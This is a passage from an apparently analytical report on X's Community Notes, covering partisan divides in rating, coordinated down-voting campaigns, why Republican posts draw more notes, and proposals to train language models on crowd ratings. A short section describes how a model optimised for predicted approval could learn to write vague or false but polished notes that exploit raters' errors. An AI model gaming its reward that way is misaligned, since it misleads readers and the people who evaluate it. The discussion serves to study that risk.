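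To check whether newcomers could explain the result, Bertani and colleagues rebuilt the second network using only contributors who had also been active in the first period. Alignment fell further, to 0.620, and the share of negative links rose further, to 0.446, so newcomers don't account for the change. However, the first network still included people who later left, and if the most partisan contributors had left, alignment would fall without anyone changing their behaviour. A second check avoids this problem by comparing the same people's inferred positions in both periods. Those positions also became less divided, though the shift was smaller than in the full sample.

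Neither check accounts for changes in the topics under debate. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the rule changed, and later research on Community Notes, discussed below, shows that disagreement over notes about the war is only partly between left and right. A surge of notes on Ukraine could therefore have weakened the division into two camps under either rule. Comparing notes on the same topics before and after the change would help separate the two explanations, but Bertani and colleagues did not break their results down by topic.

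Twitter told contributors about the change through a banner in the rating screen, which makes it more plausible that the new rule affected their ratings. Rating seems to have become less partisan around the time of the change, and the new rule is one likely cause among several.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outside evaluators judge each one. On average, about 58% of evaluators found a note from the first period helpful, compared with 64% for the second, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). With samples this small, the test would detect a true difference of that size only about a third of the time, so the result is not evidence that quality stayed the same.

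This test also provides little evidence about how well the algorithm selects notes. The researchers sampled from all the notes people wrote, whatever their status, so they measured whether contributors wrote better notes after the change. To find out whether the new rule selects better notes than the old one, they would have needed to compare the notes each rule would display.

### Disagreement beyond left and right

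The algorithm places all raters along a single dimension. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it barely improved predictions on the small Birdwatch data set, and they expected to revisit the choice as the programme grew. If people disagree along more than one dimension, a note can win approval from both sides of the divide the algorithm measures and still split raters along another.

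In the United States, the model's viewpoint factor closely follows party. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, reran the basic model, which has no information about party, on X's public ratings up to March 2025. The factor fell on one side of zero for 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress, and on the other side for 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members.

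The same researchers estimated the politics of accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament they follow. They then tested whether an account's position on its country's main political divide predicted the sign of the factor for notes on its posts. Given one note with a positive factor and one with a negative factor, the accounts' positions ordered the pair correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. A single dimension therefore captures a good part of the main disagreement in very different countries, though in Japan and Brazil it reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions as well as left against right.

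This success has a cost. The better the algorithm identifies a country's main divide, the harder it becomes for notes about that divide to pass. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election notes with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes with helpful status | All notes with helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
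| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status 39% of the time. These percentages don't measure how many accurate election notes stayed hidden, because election notes may also contain more opinion and weaker evidence.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested directly whether one line is enough. They fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and allowed a second dimension of disagreement. To check that it was real, they used the ratings data from July 2026, set aside 2% of the ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of dimensions predicted them:

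| Dimensions of disagreement | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second dimension reduced the error by 6%, about a quarter of the gain from the first, and a third dimension added almost nothing. When the researchers estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, the second dimension still helped to predict who would approve which notes on both subjects. A rater's position on it therefore seems to reflect a general outlook and not just an opinion on one subject.

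Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this outlook as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations. They did not measure trust directly, but inferred it from the topics at the far end of the second dimension, mainly COVID and Ukraine. Part of the pattern may be regional or linguistic, since raters' positions vary somewhat with the regional and language groups that X assigns. There is strong evidence that a second line of disagreement exists, but only suggestive evidence of what it means.

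The second divide matters for which notes people see. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that divided raters least along the second dimension, compared with 11.7% of those that divided them most.

Under the present rule, adding a second dimension to the model would not help these notes. If half the raters on each side in the earlier example trust health agencies, a note that cites a health agency wins over all of those raters and no others. Left and right both approve at a rate of 50%, so a one-dimensional model gives the note a factor of 0 and a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A two-dimensional model would record that the note divides people by trust, but the score would still be 0.3. In the real data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that the notes scored low in both versions of the model.

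The one-dimensional model does not show why a note scored low. A mediocre note that half of each group dislikes looks the same as a note that one group fully accepts and another rejects. X could use the missing information to require agreement across both divides, which would hide still more notes, or to accept agreement across either one, which would display more notes that people who distrust institutions reject. Which option is better depends on whose agreement a correction needs, which cannot be determined from the ratings.

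### How sensitive the rule is to biased raters

In simulations by Truong and colleagues, over 40% of helpful notes went unpublished even when raters were honest. When the simulated notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. When raters differed greatly in leniency, more than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished. The rule therefore works much better when the two camps differ in size than when notes are highly polarised or raters differ greatly in leniency.

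Much of the trouble seems to come from sparse ratings. In a small simulation where every rater judged every note and neither raters nor notes were polarised, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. No platform can expect such complete ratings, which matter most for political notes that divide raters.

Dishonest raters make matters worse. A coordinated minority of between 5% and 19% of raters was enough to keep 90% of the helpful notes it targeted from being published. The share needed depended on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. In a scenario without polarisation, notes that the group did not target were largely unaffected. A coordinated group may therefore be able to block notes that correct its own side.

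These percentages describe simulated people, and real contributors may be harder to coordinate or easier to detect. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what appears to be a real attempt. During the 2024 British general election, a group of five X accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. An unusually high proportion of the notes the group targeted lost their helpful status.

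In this case, as in the Telegram campaign against the Kennedy note in the United States, people tried to use the agreement requirement for party advantage. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, so the evidence does not show that the party itself was involved. The five accounts may not have caused all the losses, because ordinary Conservative supporters may have rejected the same notes. Some of the group's objections were reasonable, and some notes survived.

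### Why the rule cannot correct the choice of posts

Everything in the scoring formula concerns a note that somebody has already written and the people who rated it. There is no term for the misleading posts that contributors saw and left alone. For a post with a given level of misleadingness *m*, the chance of a visible correction is the product of two probabilities:

P(visible note | *m*, party) = P(someone writes a note | *m*, party) × P(the note gains helpful status | written, *m*, party)

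The bridging algorithm directly affects only the second probability, that a note gains helpful status once it is written. Suppose contributors write notes on 60% of misleading Republican posts and 20% of equally misleading Democratic ones. Under a majority vote that favours Democratic raters, 15% of the notes on Republican posts and 5% of those on Democratic posts might gain helpful status. Visible corrections would then appear on 9% of the Republican posts and 1% of the Democratic ones, a ratio of nine to one.

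If an even-handed rule displays 10% of the notes on each side, the figures become 6% and 2%. The ratio falls to three to one, the same as in the notes that contributors wrote. To remove the remaining imbalance, the rule would have to hold notes on Republican posts to a stricter standard than notes on Democratic posts, which would make it biased.

Wojcik and colleagues recognised this limit, warning that letting contributors decide which tweets need context could bias which tweets receive notes. They found that the number of views was the main predictor of whether a tweet got a note. Contributors came across most of the tweets they worked on while using Twitter normally, so the accounts they followed influenced which tweets they had a chance to correct.

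A small group of contributors also has a large influence on which posts get notes. By March 2025, about 405,000 people had earned the right to write notes, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 1% of them, around 4,000 people, had written 31.2% of all notes. Posts by 1,000 accounts had attracted 35.8% of the notes. If those writers lean one way, or concentrate on the same prominent opponents, the rule cannot add the notes that a more balanced group would have written.

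Writers tend to produce notes that suit their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell on the same side of the main divide as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This may be partly because people write and rate notes on the same subjects, which influences the estimate of their own position. But we would also expect this pattern if contributors mostly correct their opponents. The algorithm can reject a note that only one side likes, but it does not reject a fair note for correcting an opponent's error.

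The rule may indirectly influence which posts writers choose to annotate, because they want their notes displayed. In the 2026 data, notes that mentioned scams or fraud gained helpful status 27.2% of the time, compared with 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. This gives writers another reason to avoid politics, which would reduce the number of partisan corrections but would not make the remaining ones more evenly split between the parties.

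Raters also choose which notes to rate. The algorithm can adjust for the viewpoint of a right-leaning person who rates a note, but not for the opinions of those who saw it and didn't rate it. If ten right-leaning users approve a note and ninety others on the right dislike it but don't rate it, the recorded approval among right-leaning users is 100%. To estimate what both sides think, a platform would have to ask a random sample of users from each.

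## Why Republican posts receive more notes than Democratic posts

The notes that X displays correct Republicans far more often than Democrats. For notes written between January 2023 and June 2024, Renault and colleagues found a ratio of 2.3 to 1, and they concluded that Republicans share more misleading posts. But the bridging algorithm selects only from notes that contributors have written, so the ratio could also reflect who writes notes and whom they choose to correct. A model trained on these notes could therefore learn contributors' habits rather than a real difference in how often each party's posts are misleading.

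### What the 2.3 figure counts

Published descriptions of the result differ. The paper's abstract reports "2.3 times more" flagged posts by Republicans, which could mean 2.3 or 3.3 times as many, and does not specify whether a proposed note counts as a flag. In an earlier version of the abstract, Renault and colleagues wrote "131% more", which means 2.31 times as many. The press release *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) rounded the figure to twice as many.

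The full paper shows that 2.3 is the ratio for notes with helpful status. The ratio for proposed notes is 1.5:

| | Republican authors | Democratic authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 | about 87,200 | 1.50 |
| Share that gained helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Notes with helpful status | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The paper describes the last row as posts, but it appears to count notes, because the two numbers add up to the 19,569 helpful notes in the data and a post can have more than one. The final ratio is the product of the two above it. Contributors proposed about 50% more notes on Republican posts than on Democratic posts, and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to gain helpful status. Overall, 9.0% of the notes gained that status. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* later found almost the same rate, 8.9%, for human-written notes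 from September 2025 to March 2026.

Republican posts receive more notes because the Republican accounts that receive notes get more of them on average, not because there are more such accounts. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) used the same data and counted 18,251 Republican and 20,889 Democratic accounts with at least one proposed note. The Republican accounts averaged 7.2 notes each and the Democratic accounts 4.2.

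Which party appears to be corrected most can depend on whether one counts proposed or displayed notes. In Germany, SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* examined almost 9,000 German-language notes with at least 20 ratings each. Green politicians drew more notes than those of any other party, but raters found few of these notes helpful, and the notes that X displayed showed no clear political trend. In the United States, Republican posts receive more notes by either count, and the gap is wider among displayed notes.

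### How the researchers assigned party and checked the base rate

Renault and colleagues labelled an author Republican or Democratic only if at least two of three methods agreed. The first two methods used the accounts that the author followed. The third used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the author from their 500 most recent tweets when the first two disagreed or one of them produced no label.

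Used alone, the two network methods give smaller ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. The combined ratio may be higher because it contains fewer random labelling errors, which tend to shrink the gap. But GPT-4o mini may also have labelled party partly by the kinds of claims that attract notes, which would exaggerate the gap. All three ratios show a gap in the same direction, so the labelling method affects its size more than whether it exists. Accounting for sampling error alone, the combined ratio ranges from about 2.0 to 2.7.

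Republicans would also receive more notes if they posted more. To check this, the researchers collected 474,394 English-language tweets containing the word "the", posted between January 2014 and November 2024. The Republican share of these tweets rose considerably after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, but Democrats still posted more.

This rules out the simplest explanation, but a count of all posts is a poor guide to what contributors see. It gives a remark about the weather with a dozen readers the same weight as a political claim with five million, while contributors mostly annotate widely viewed posts. If Republican posts about politics reached more people in 2023 and 2024, they would have attracted more notes even if the same share of each party's posts was misleading.

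### The case that Republicans shared more misleading posts

Notes on Republican posts gained helpful status more often than notes on Democratic posts. After Renault and colleagues adjusted for the post's topic and its author's follower count, verified status and number of tweets, a note on a Republican post still had 63% higher odds of gaining that status. This is the paper's best argument against the explanation that Democratic contributors covered Republican posts with weak, partisan notes. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so such notes should have failed more often than notes on Democratic posts.

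However, hopeless notes on Democratic posts also widen the difference in success rates. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's tweets, and only 13 gained helpful status. If contributors had written 10,000 fewer failed notes on Democratic posts, the Democratic success rate would have been 7.7% instead of 6.8%, but the number of displayed notes, and so the 2.3 ratio, would have stayed the same. The ratio of displayed notes is therefore a better measure than either the proposed notes or the success rates alone.

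The gap also varies by subject. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 81.9% of those about health, 73.3% of those about politics, 68.8% of those about science, 63.7% of those about the economy and 66.9% of those about other subjects. Having more Democratic than Republican note writers would not explain why the Republican share was so much higher for health than for the economy, unless the Democratic writers were especially drawn to health. The two-to-one gap on other subjects is also hard to attribute entirely to political rivalry, although contributors may know an author's party whatever the post is about.

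Better evidence comes from research that does not rely on Community Notes. In one study, Mosleh and colleagues found that accounts using Trump hashtags before the 2020 election shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as accounts using Biden hashtags. The quality ratings covered 60 sites, split equally among mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news outlets.

The researchers also found an association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other data sets, which together covered 2016 to 2023 and included people from 16 countries. They counted the links people shared, so the difference could not have come from volunteers choosing which posts to check.

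This evidence is also imperfect, because a site's rating does not establish whether a particular article is false, and most posts contain no link. David Rand, who co-wrote both studies, cautioned that the users in the 2020 sample were not representative of Americans and that the results cover one period. Still, the link data and the notes data have different flaws and point in the same direction, so Republicans on X probably did share more misleading posts than Democrats in 2023 and 2024, though not necessarily 2.3 times as many.

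Mosleh and colleagues argued about Twitter's suspensions that a platform can expect neutral rules to produce unequal sanctions when one political group shares more misinformation than the other. Rand added that the same argument would apply if liberals had shared more.

Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, have both defended replacing professional fact-checkers with user notes by saying the professionals were biased against Republicans. Renault and colleagues argue that their result undercuts this reasoning, because a crowd that must agree across viewpoints also corrects Republicans more. The result does weaken the claim that the professionals' politics caused the earlier imbalance, but a crowd can have its own biases, and requiring agreement across viewpoints does not remove all of them.

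### What the pool of writers could explain

The 1.5-to-1 gap in proposed notes could arise even if the two parties' posts were equally misleading. Suppose contributors challenge the other party's posts more often than their own side's by the ratios from the Birdwatch pilot, 3 to 1 for Democrats and 1.5 to 1 for Republicans. Suppose also that both parties publish the same number of equally misleading posts, every contributor writes the same number of notes, and each side writes 100 in total:

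| Writers | Notes on Republican posts | Notes on Democratic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75 | 25 |
| Republicans | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 115 | 85 |

Republicans receive 1.35 times as many notes as Democrats. If Democrats write 140 of the 200 notes, Republicans receive 129 and Democrats 71, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Renault and colleagues found that 60% of proposed notes were on Republican posts. A modest surplus of Democratic writers would be enough to produce that share, since Democrats would need to write only 57% of the notes.

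The same mechanism explains displayed notes much less well. If notes on both parties' posts were displayed at the same rate, Republican posts would receive 70% of displayed notes only if Democrats wrote 85% of all notes. That is possible but unlikely, because the pilot's contributors were close to politically balanced on average.

The example also favours this explanation by attributing the Birdwatch ratios entirely to preference, although Republican tweets in the pilot may have contained more to correct.

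Suppose instead that partisans on both sides were equally biased, each about 2.1 times as likely to challenge an opponent's post as an equally misleading post from their own side. If each side wrote the same number of notes and the posts were equally misleading, Republican and Democratic posts would receive equal numbers of notes. Democrats would now have to write 78% of the notes to produce the observed share of proposed notes on Republican posts. How much the pool of writers can explain therefore depends on why Democrats had the higher ratio in the pilot, which we cannot determine from the pilot data.

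X hides contributors' identities, so the party mix of the people who wrote notes in 2023 and 2024 is unknown. Renault and colleagues conclude that this mix cannot explain why Republican posts receive more notes. If too many Democratic writers caused the imbalance, they reason, the bridging algorithm should shrink it, but it grew from 1.5 among proposed notes to 2.3 among those rated helpful.

That conclusion is too strong, because the algorithm cannot make up for notes that nobody wrote. If Democratic writers found more of the other side's errors simply because more Democrats were looking, their notes could all be sound and the imbalance would remain. The growth from 1.5 to 2.3 requires another cause, and more flagrant errors in Republican posts are a plausible one. But this would not show that writers' choice of targets contributed nothing to the original 1.5.

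### What the raters could explain

Raters could have caused some of that growth if they were more willing to approve notes on Republican posts. Nudo and colleagues estimated raters' politics from 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by authors with a known party. They counted approving a note that calls a Republican's post misleading as a Democratic signal and rejecting it as a Republican one, and reversed the signals for posts by Democrats. Each rater's score is the balance of these signals, from −1 (always Democratic) to 1 (always Republican).

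Among people who had given at least 30 ratings, the average score was −0.08, a slight Democratic lean. This could simply reflect the larger number of notes on Republican posts, because a rater with no party preference could get the same score. For example, someone might rate 60 notes on Republican posts and 40 on Democratic posts, and approve 70% of each. Approving a note on a Republican post counts as a Democratic signal and rejecting it counts as a Republican one, with the reverse for Democratic posts. This rater would give 54 Democratic signals (42 approvals and 12 rejections) and 46 Republican signals (28 approvals and 18 rejections), for a score of −0.08.

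The most active tenth of raters leaned clearly Republican, and about 20% of raters gave 80% of all ratings. A few raters can affect which notes the public sees. When the researchers reran X's code without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their helpful status. They did not report which party's posts these notes corrected, so the experiment does not show whether those raters' influence favours either party. If the most active raters do favour Republicans, their influence would more likely narrow the gap in notes between the parties than widen it.

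Raters' reactions to sources are also evidence against a simple left-leaning bias. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) found that citing a left-leaning source lowered the odds of a helpful rating by 3.8%, while citing an equally biased right-leaning source lowered them by 1.5%. Raters who favoured the left would be expected to penalise right-leaning sources more. However, both effects are small, and the sources may differ in ways other than their politics.

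Raters could still widen the gap if Democrats defend their own side's posts more firmly than Republicans do, because notes on Democratic posts would then be less likely to win agreement. Displayed notes disappear more often from left-leaning authors' posts, which fits this account but would also fit if those notes were weaker. In the pilot, however, Republicans judged the other side's notes more harshly than Democrats did, which points the other way. Overall, the evidence that raters widened the gap is weak.

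### The posts users ask about and the posts contributors correct

The study of note requests by Chuai and colleagues allows a closer look at the choice of targets, because it includes posts that contributors left alone. Of the requested posts, 53.6% received a note. The researchers scored authors from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican) by the public figures they followed:

| Requested posts | Average partisan score of author |
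|---|---|
| All | −0.035 |
| With a note | 0.023 |
| Without a note | −0.095 |

Requests and notes lean in opposite directions, but only very slightly compared with the spread of the scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.77. The lean toward Democratic posts in requests doesn't necessarily mean that requesters were hostile to Democrats, since Democrats seem to post more on X.

The difference between posts with and without notes is more informative. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that a requested post by an author at the Republican end of the scale had about 50% higher odds of receiving a note than one by an author at the Democratic end. After the researchers adjusted for misleadingness and other features, the difference was only 11%, so most of the raw gap is associated with these features. Among political posts, where partisan selection should be strongest, the adjusted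 difference was larger, about 26%.

These adjusted figures could be too low. One of the author characteristics is a "misinformation exposure score", which measures how often the public figures an author follows have made claims rated false by PolitiFact, a professional fact-checking organisation. The partisan score is also based on the public figures an author follows, so adjusting for misinformation exposure may remove part of the effect of party. If contributors target people in certain political circles, some of that targeting would be attributed to misinformation exposure instead of party.

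The figures could also be too high if GPT-4.1 missed some of what made Republican posts misleading. Chuai and colleagues tested the model on 1,065 statements that PolitiFact had already rated, and it agreed with 80% of the verdicts. That is an overall rate, so the errors could still fall more heavily on one party. The researchers could also obtain partisan scores for only 45.8% of authors.

Requests from the wider public did little to change which party contributors corrected. After X alerted its top writers to a requested post, they were more likely to choose political posts and posts that GPT-4.1 considered misleading. But the partisan lean of the authors they chose did not differ significantly from that of the authors they chose without an alert.

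### What a model would learn about targets

A model trained to predict which posts end up with a displayed note would be trained on about seven Republican examples for every three Democratic ones. It would learn how likely a post is to be corrected on X, which depends only partly on how misleading the post is. In these data, accurate posts look the same as misleading Democratic posts that contributors overlooked and misleading posts on divisive subjects whose notes never won agreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that such subjects are systematically under-corrected. Hiding the author's name and party from the model would help only a little, because the topic and vocabulary of a political post often reveal its side.

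The model could even enlarge the bias. Suppose contributors write notes on 30% of misleading Republican posts and 20% of equally misleading Democratic posts, and the model learns both probabilities perfectly. If an automated account then writes notes only on posts that the model gives more than a 25% chance of getting a note from contributors, it will correct all the misleading Republican posts and none of the Democratic ones.

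Forcing the program to correct both parties equally often would not solve the problem. Suppose Republicans publish 1.5 times as many misleading posts as Democrats. A program that reproduced the 2.3 ratio would be about 1.5 times as likely to correct a misleading Republican post as an equally misleading Democratic one. A program that issued equal numbers of notes would be about as biased in the opposite direction, because it would be 1.5 times as likely to correct the Democratic post.

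To check whether equally misleading posts are equally likely to be corrected, researchers would need a random sample of posts, including those without notes, and a politically balanced group to judge the posts without seeing who wrote them. They would also have to give widely viewed posts more weight, because leaving one uncorrected misleads more people. Renault and colleagues started from posts with notes, Chuai and colleagues from posts with requests, and Mosleh and colleagues from links to news sites, so none of their ratios can establish what share of an automated system's corrections should go to each party's posts.

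## Proposals to train correction models on crowd judgments

X publishes its notes and ratings, so developers can use them to train language models that write corrections. They can train a model to imitate all submitted notes, or only the notes that X displayed. They can also reward it for writing notes that win high average approval, or notes that people on both sides are likely to approve. Each method passes on a different part of the crowd's partisanship to the model.

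### Imitating contributors' notes

Imitation training adjusts a model until the notes in its training data become as probable as possible. For each post and note, it increases this quantity:

log P(note | post)

The formula has no term for whether a note is accurate or fair. If 70% of the notes on some kind of post contain an argument that favours the left and 30% contain one that favours the right, about 70% of the notes generated on such posts by a model that fits the data perfectly will contain the left-leaning argument.

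Many submitted notes are also weak examples to learn from. For *GITSEARCH* (2026), Singh, Jaidka and colleagues collected the notes on 78,698 posts about US politics and found that only 3.57% had helpful status. Raters had rejected 4.19%, and about 92% were undecided. Almost 23% of the notes cited no source. An undecided note can still be good, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that most notes fall on their author's side of the main political divide. A model that imitates all of them will learn to write with the typical contributor's political slant.

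Training only on displayed notes removes much of the one-sided text, because those notes have already passed the bridging algorithm, but it also leaves far less data. Judging from the figures that Singh and colleagues give for their test set, only about 4,900 of the 78,698 posts had a helpful note.

Displayed notes are also disproportionately about subjects on which people can agree. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board, roughly half of helpful notes concern "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle. That estimate comes from a language-model classifier and a manual check of only 50 notes, but it fits the low success rates of notes on elections and immigration. A model trained on displayed notes would have many examples of how to correct a fake celebrity story and few of how to correct a false claim about immigration.

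### Rewarding approval

Training by imitation leaves out information in raters' verdicts, such as why a note failed and with which raters. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a note, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to write notes that score well. The result depends on how the developer combines many people's ratings into one score.

Suppose 70% of the audience leans left and 30% leans right. A model can write correction X, which mainly pleases the left, or correction Y, which pleases both sides equally. Correction Z is the mirror image of X:

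| Correction | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average over the audience | Average with sides weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30% | 72% | 60% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Z | 30% | 90% | 48% | 60% |

A model rewarded for average approval learns to write correction X, which averages 72% approval, rather than correction Y, which averages 70%. If both sides are weighted equally, Y scores higher, at 70% to 60%. The bias is clearer when X is compared with correction Z, which favors the opposite side. Each pleases one side and annoys the other to the same degree, but X averages 24 points more because more raters are on the side it pleases.

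If the left makes up a share *p* of the audience, X's average approval is 0.3 + 0.6*p*, which exceeds Y's 0.7 when *p* is above two-thirds. A small change in who rates the corrections could therefore change which one the model learns to write, even if nobody changed their mind about either.

The bridging algorithm's helpfulness score removes the larger side's advantage in much the same way as equal weighting. In the simplified version used earlier, where the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2, X scores 0.40 and Y scores 0.50, so both would reach the threshold for display. But a model trained to maximise the score would keep moving from X towards Y, so the formula sets a higher standard when used as a reward than when used to decide what to display.

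Equal weighting doesn't always favour the more balanced note. A note with 100% approval on the left and 45% on the right averages 72.5% and scores higher than Y. To prevent this, a developer could use the lower of the two approval rates as the reward, which is 45% for this note and 70% for Y. But either side could then more easily give a note a low score, even if the note is accurate.

None of these rewards measures accuracy. Y would get the same approval rates whether it improved on X by dropping a sneering phrase or citing a source that both sides trust, or softened X by leaving out the fact the right dislikes.

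### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback, a training method that uses agreement across viewpoints as its reward. Several of them worked on Community Notes at X. Their paper is a research plan, with no trained model or experiment.

The method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies commonly use to make chatbots helpful. In that technique, a fairly small group of people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Companies then use those predictions to train the chatbot, because asking people about every answer would take too long.

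Li and colleagues would have the reward model predict how several types of user would rate a draft note. The system would then combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score and train the language model to increase it. A simpler reward model could predict the final score directly, but predicting the separate ratings lets a developer see whether a low score reflects mild dislike from all types of user or strong opposition from one side.

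People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appear. X has since built a note writer on similar principles, described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

Methods that learn from "community feedback" do not always adjust for viewpoint. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the term for a method that learns from citations to predict which of two papers scientists will receive better. Citations measure popularity, so the reward is closer to average approval than to agreement between people with opposing views.

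### Bland notes and persuasive errors

Training a model to maximise a score, such as predicted agreement, tends to make its writing more uniform than training it to imitate contributors, which reproduces their variety, good and bad. Once the model has found the highest-scoring approach, using any other would lower its score. Li and colleagues warn that notes could converge on a single "optimally inoffensive" style.

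Corrections could lose substance as well as style. Suppose a politician gives a false unemployment figure. One note says the figure is wrong and gives the correct number, while another says only that the figure lacks context. If the politician's supporters object less to the vaguer note, it can earn a higher reward even though it tells readers less.

Li and colleagues also suggest rewarding notes that are new in style or approach the research from a different angle, and letting the model learn from human examples. This would encourage the model to keep experimenting. However, a reward for novelty applies to any difference, whether or not it improves the note, so someone still has to judge the results.

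A second danger is that the model learns to write false notes that seem fair and well researched. If raters sometimes mistake polish for accuracy, training will teach the model to exploit that mistake. Li and colleagues expect this risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They suggest helping raters with a debate between two AI systems, one attacking a note's sources and logic and the other defending them.

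Errors in the reward model can also bring back the larger side's advantage. Suppose the training data contain few ratings from right-leaning people on a subject, and the reward model therefore puts their approval of X at 55% instead of 30%. With the sides weighted equally, X now scores 72.5% and beats Y. Training favors high-scoring notes, so it will tend to favor notes like X whose scores are too high. Giving both sides equal weight helps only if the reward model predicts each side's approval about equally well.

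### Supernotes

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, tested using predicted agreement to choose between notes. Because 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never have one displayed, they wanted to combine the undecided notes on a post into a single note that more people would accept.

Their system first uses GPT-4o mini to generate 100 candidate summaries, varying the selection and order of the existing notes it provides. The prompt includes a description of Community Notes and instructions to use neutral wording that would appeal to people with diverse opinions. The system discards candidates that include speculation or opinion, exceed 280 characters excluding links, or contain a link not found in the existing notes.

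A second program, the helpfulness model, then predicts how particular people would rate each remaining candidate. It uses numerical summaries of the post and the note, along with the rater's leniency and rater factor from X's algorithm. De and colleagues trained it on 2.1 million public ratings. On later, unseen ratings, it scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The system uses these predictions to simulate a jury, drawing each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. If each of 100 jurors has a 60% chance of calling a note helpful, this produces about 60 approvals, whereas taking each juror's most likely answer would produce 100. Drawing ratings at random instead of taking the most likely answer reduced the average error in predicted helpfulness scores from 0.16 to 0.09. The candidate with the highest simulated score becomes the Supernote.

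This process uses the reward only to select among the language model's drafts, whereas reinforcement learning would use it to train the model. The experiment therefore tests whether predicted agreement can identify better notes, as it must for reinforcement learning from community feedback to work.

De and colleagues recruited 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, and showed each person 12 posts from a pool of 100. For every post, participants compared the Supernote with the existing note that had the highest helpfulness score, without knowing which was which:

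| Measure | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Chosen as the more helpful note | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Helpfulness score from X's algorithm | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Participants also rated Supernotes higher for sources, clarity, coverage and neutral language. This is good evidence that the system can improve on the notes available for a post. Part of the improvement came from summarising several notes. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate summary 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury helped, but less than the first comparison might suggest.

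The published results don't show whether both sides benefited, because De and colleagues recruited equal numbers from the left and the right but reported only pooled results. If the two groups made the same number of judgments, an overall preference of about 75% could mean 75% on each side, or 95% on one and 55% on the other. The higher score from X's algorithm suggests that the support was not entirely one-sided, but very strong support from one side can also raise that score.

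The scores also suggest that the helpfulness model overestimated Supernotes' scores. De and colleagues used only posts for which it predicted a Supernote score above 0.40, the threshold for display. The average score from real participants was 0.32, so the average Supernote in this test would not have been displayed. Choosing the best of 100 candidates favours those with overestimated scores, which could explain the shortfall. Sparse ratings could also explain it, since each note had only about five and X's algorithm is designed to give cautious scores in such cases.

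Supernotes depend on what contributors have already written. If every note on a post comes from one side, the system can soften the wording but cannot introduce a source that those contributors omitted. It also has nothing to summarise on posts that contributors have ignored. Singh and colleagues found that a simplified version could not run on 46% of their 488 test posts because those posts had no undecided notes.

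Their own system avoids this problem. It identifies what is missing from a post and any existing notes, then searches the web for it. It wrote notes for 99% of the test posts, and human judges preferred them to displayed human notes in 69% of comparisons. But all the systems in the test, including those that searched without using contributors' notes, cited sources that leaned left of centre on average, so removing contributors' links might not remove this lean.

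### What models inherited in two earlier experiments

Research done before Community Notes had automated writers gives more direct evidence of what models pick up from their training data. *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023) describes a program that replied to false tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The tweets made four kinds of claim, including that the vaccines contained microchips or altered people's DNA.

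The researchers collected 754 replies from ordinary Twitter users disputing such tweets. About 38% of the replies were rude and 76% offered no evidence. Because these were poor examples, they also had 17 students write 591 replies after reading guidance on how to correct people effectively. They then trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with rewards for politeness, clear refutation, evidence, fluency and relevance.

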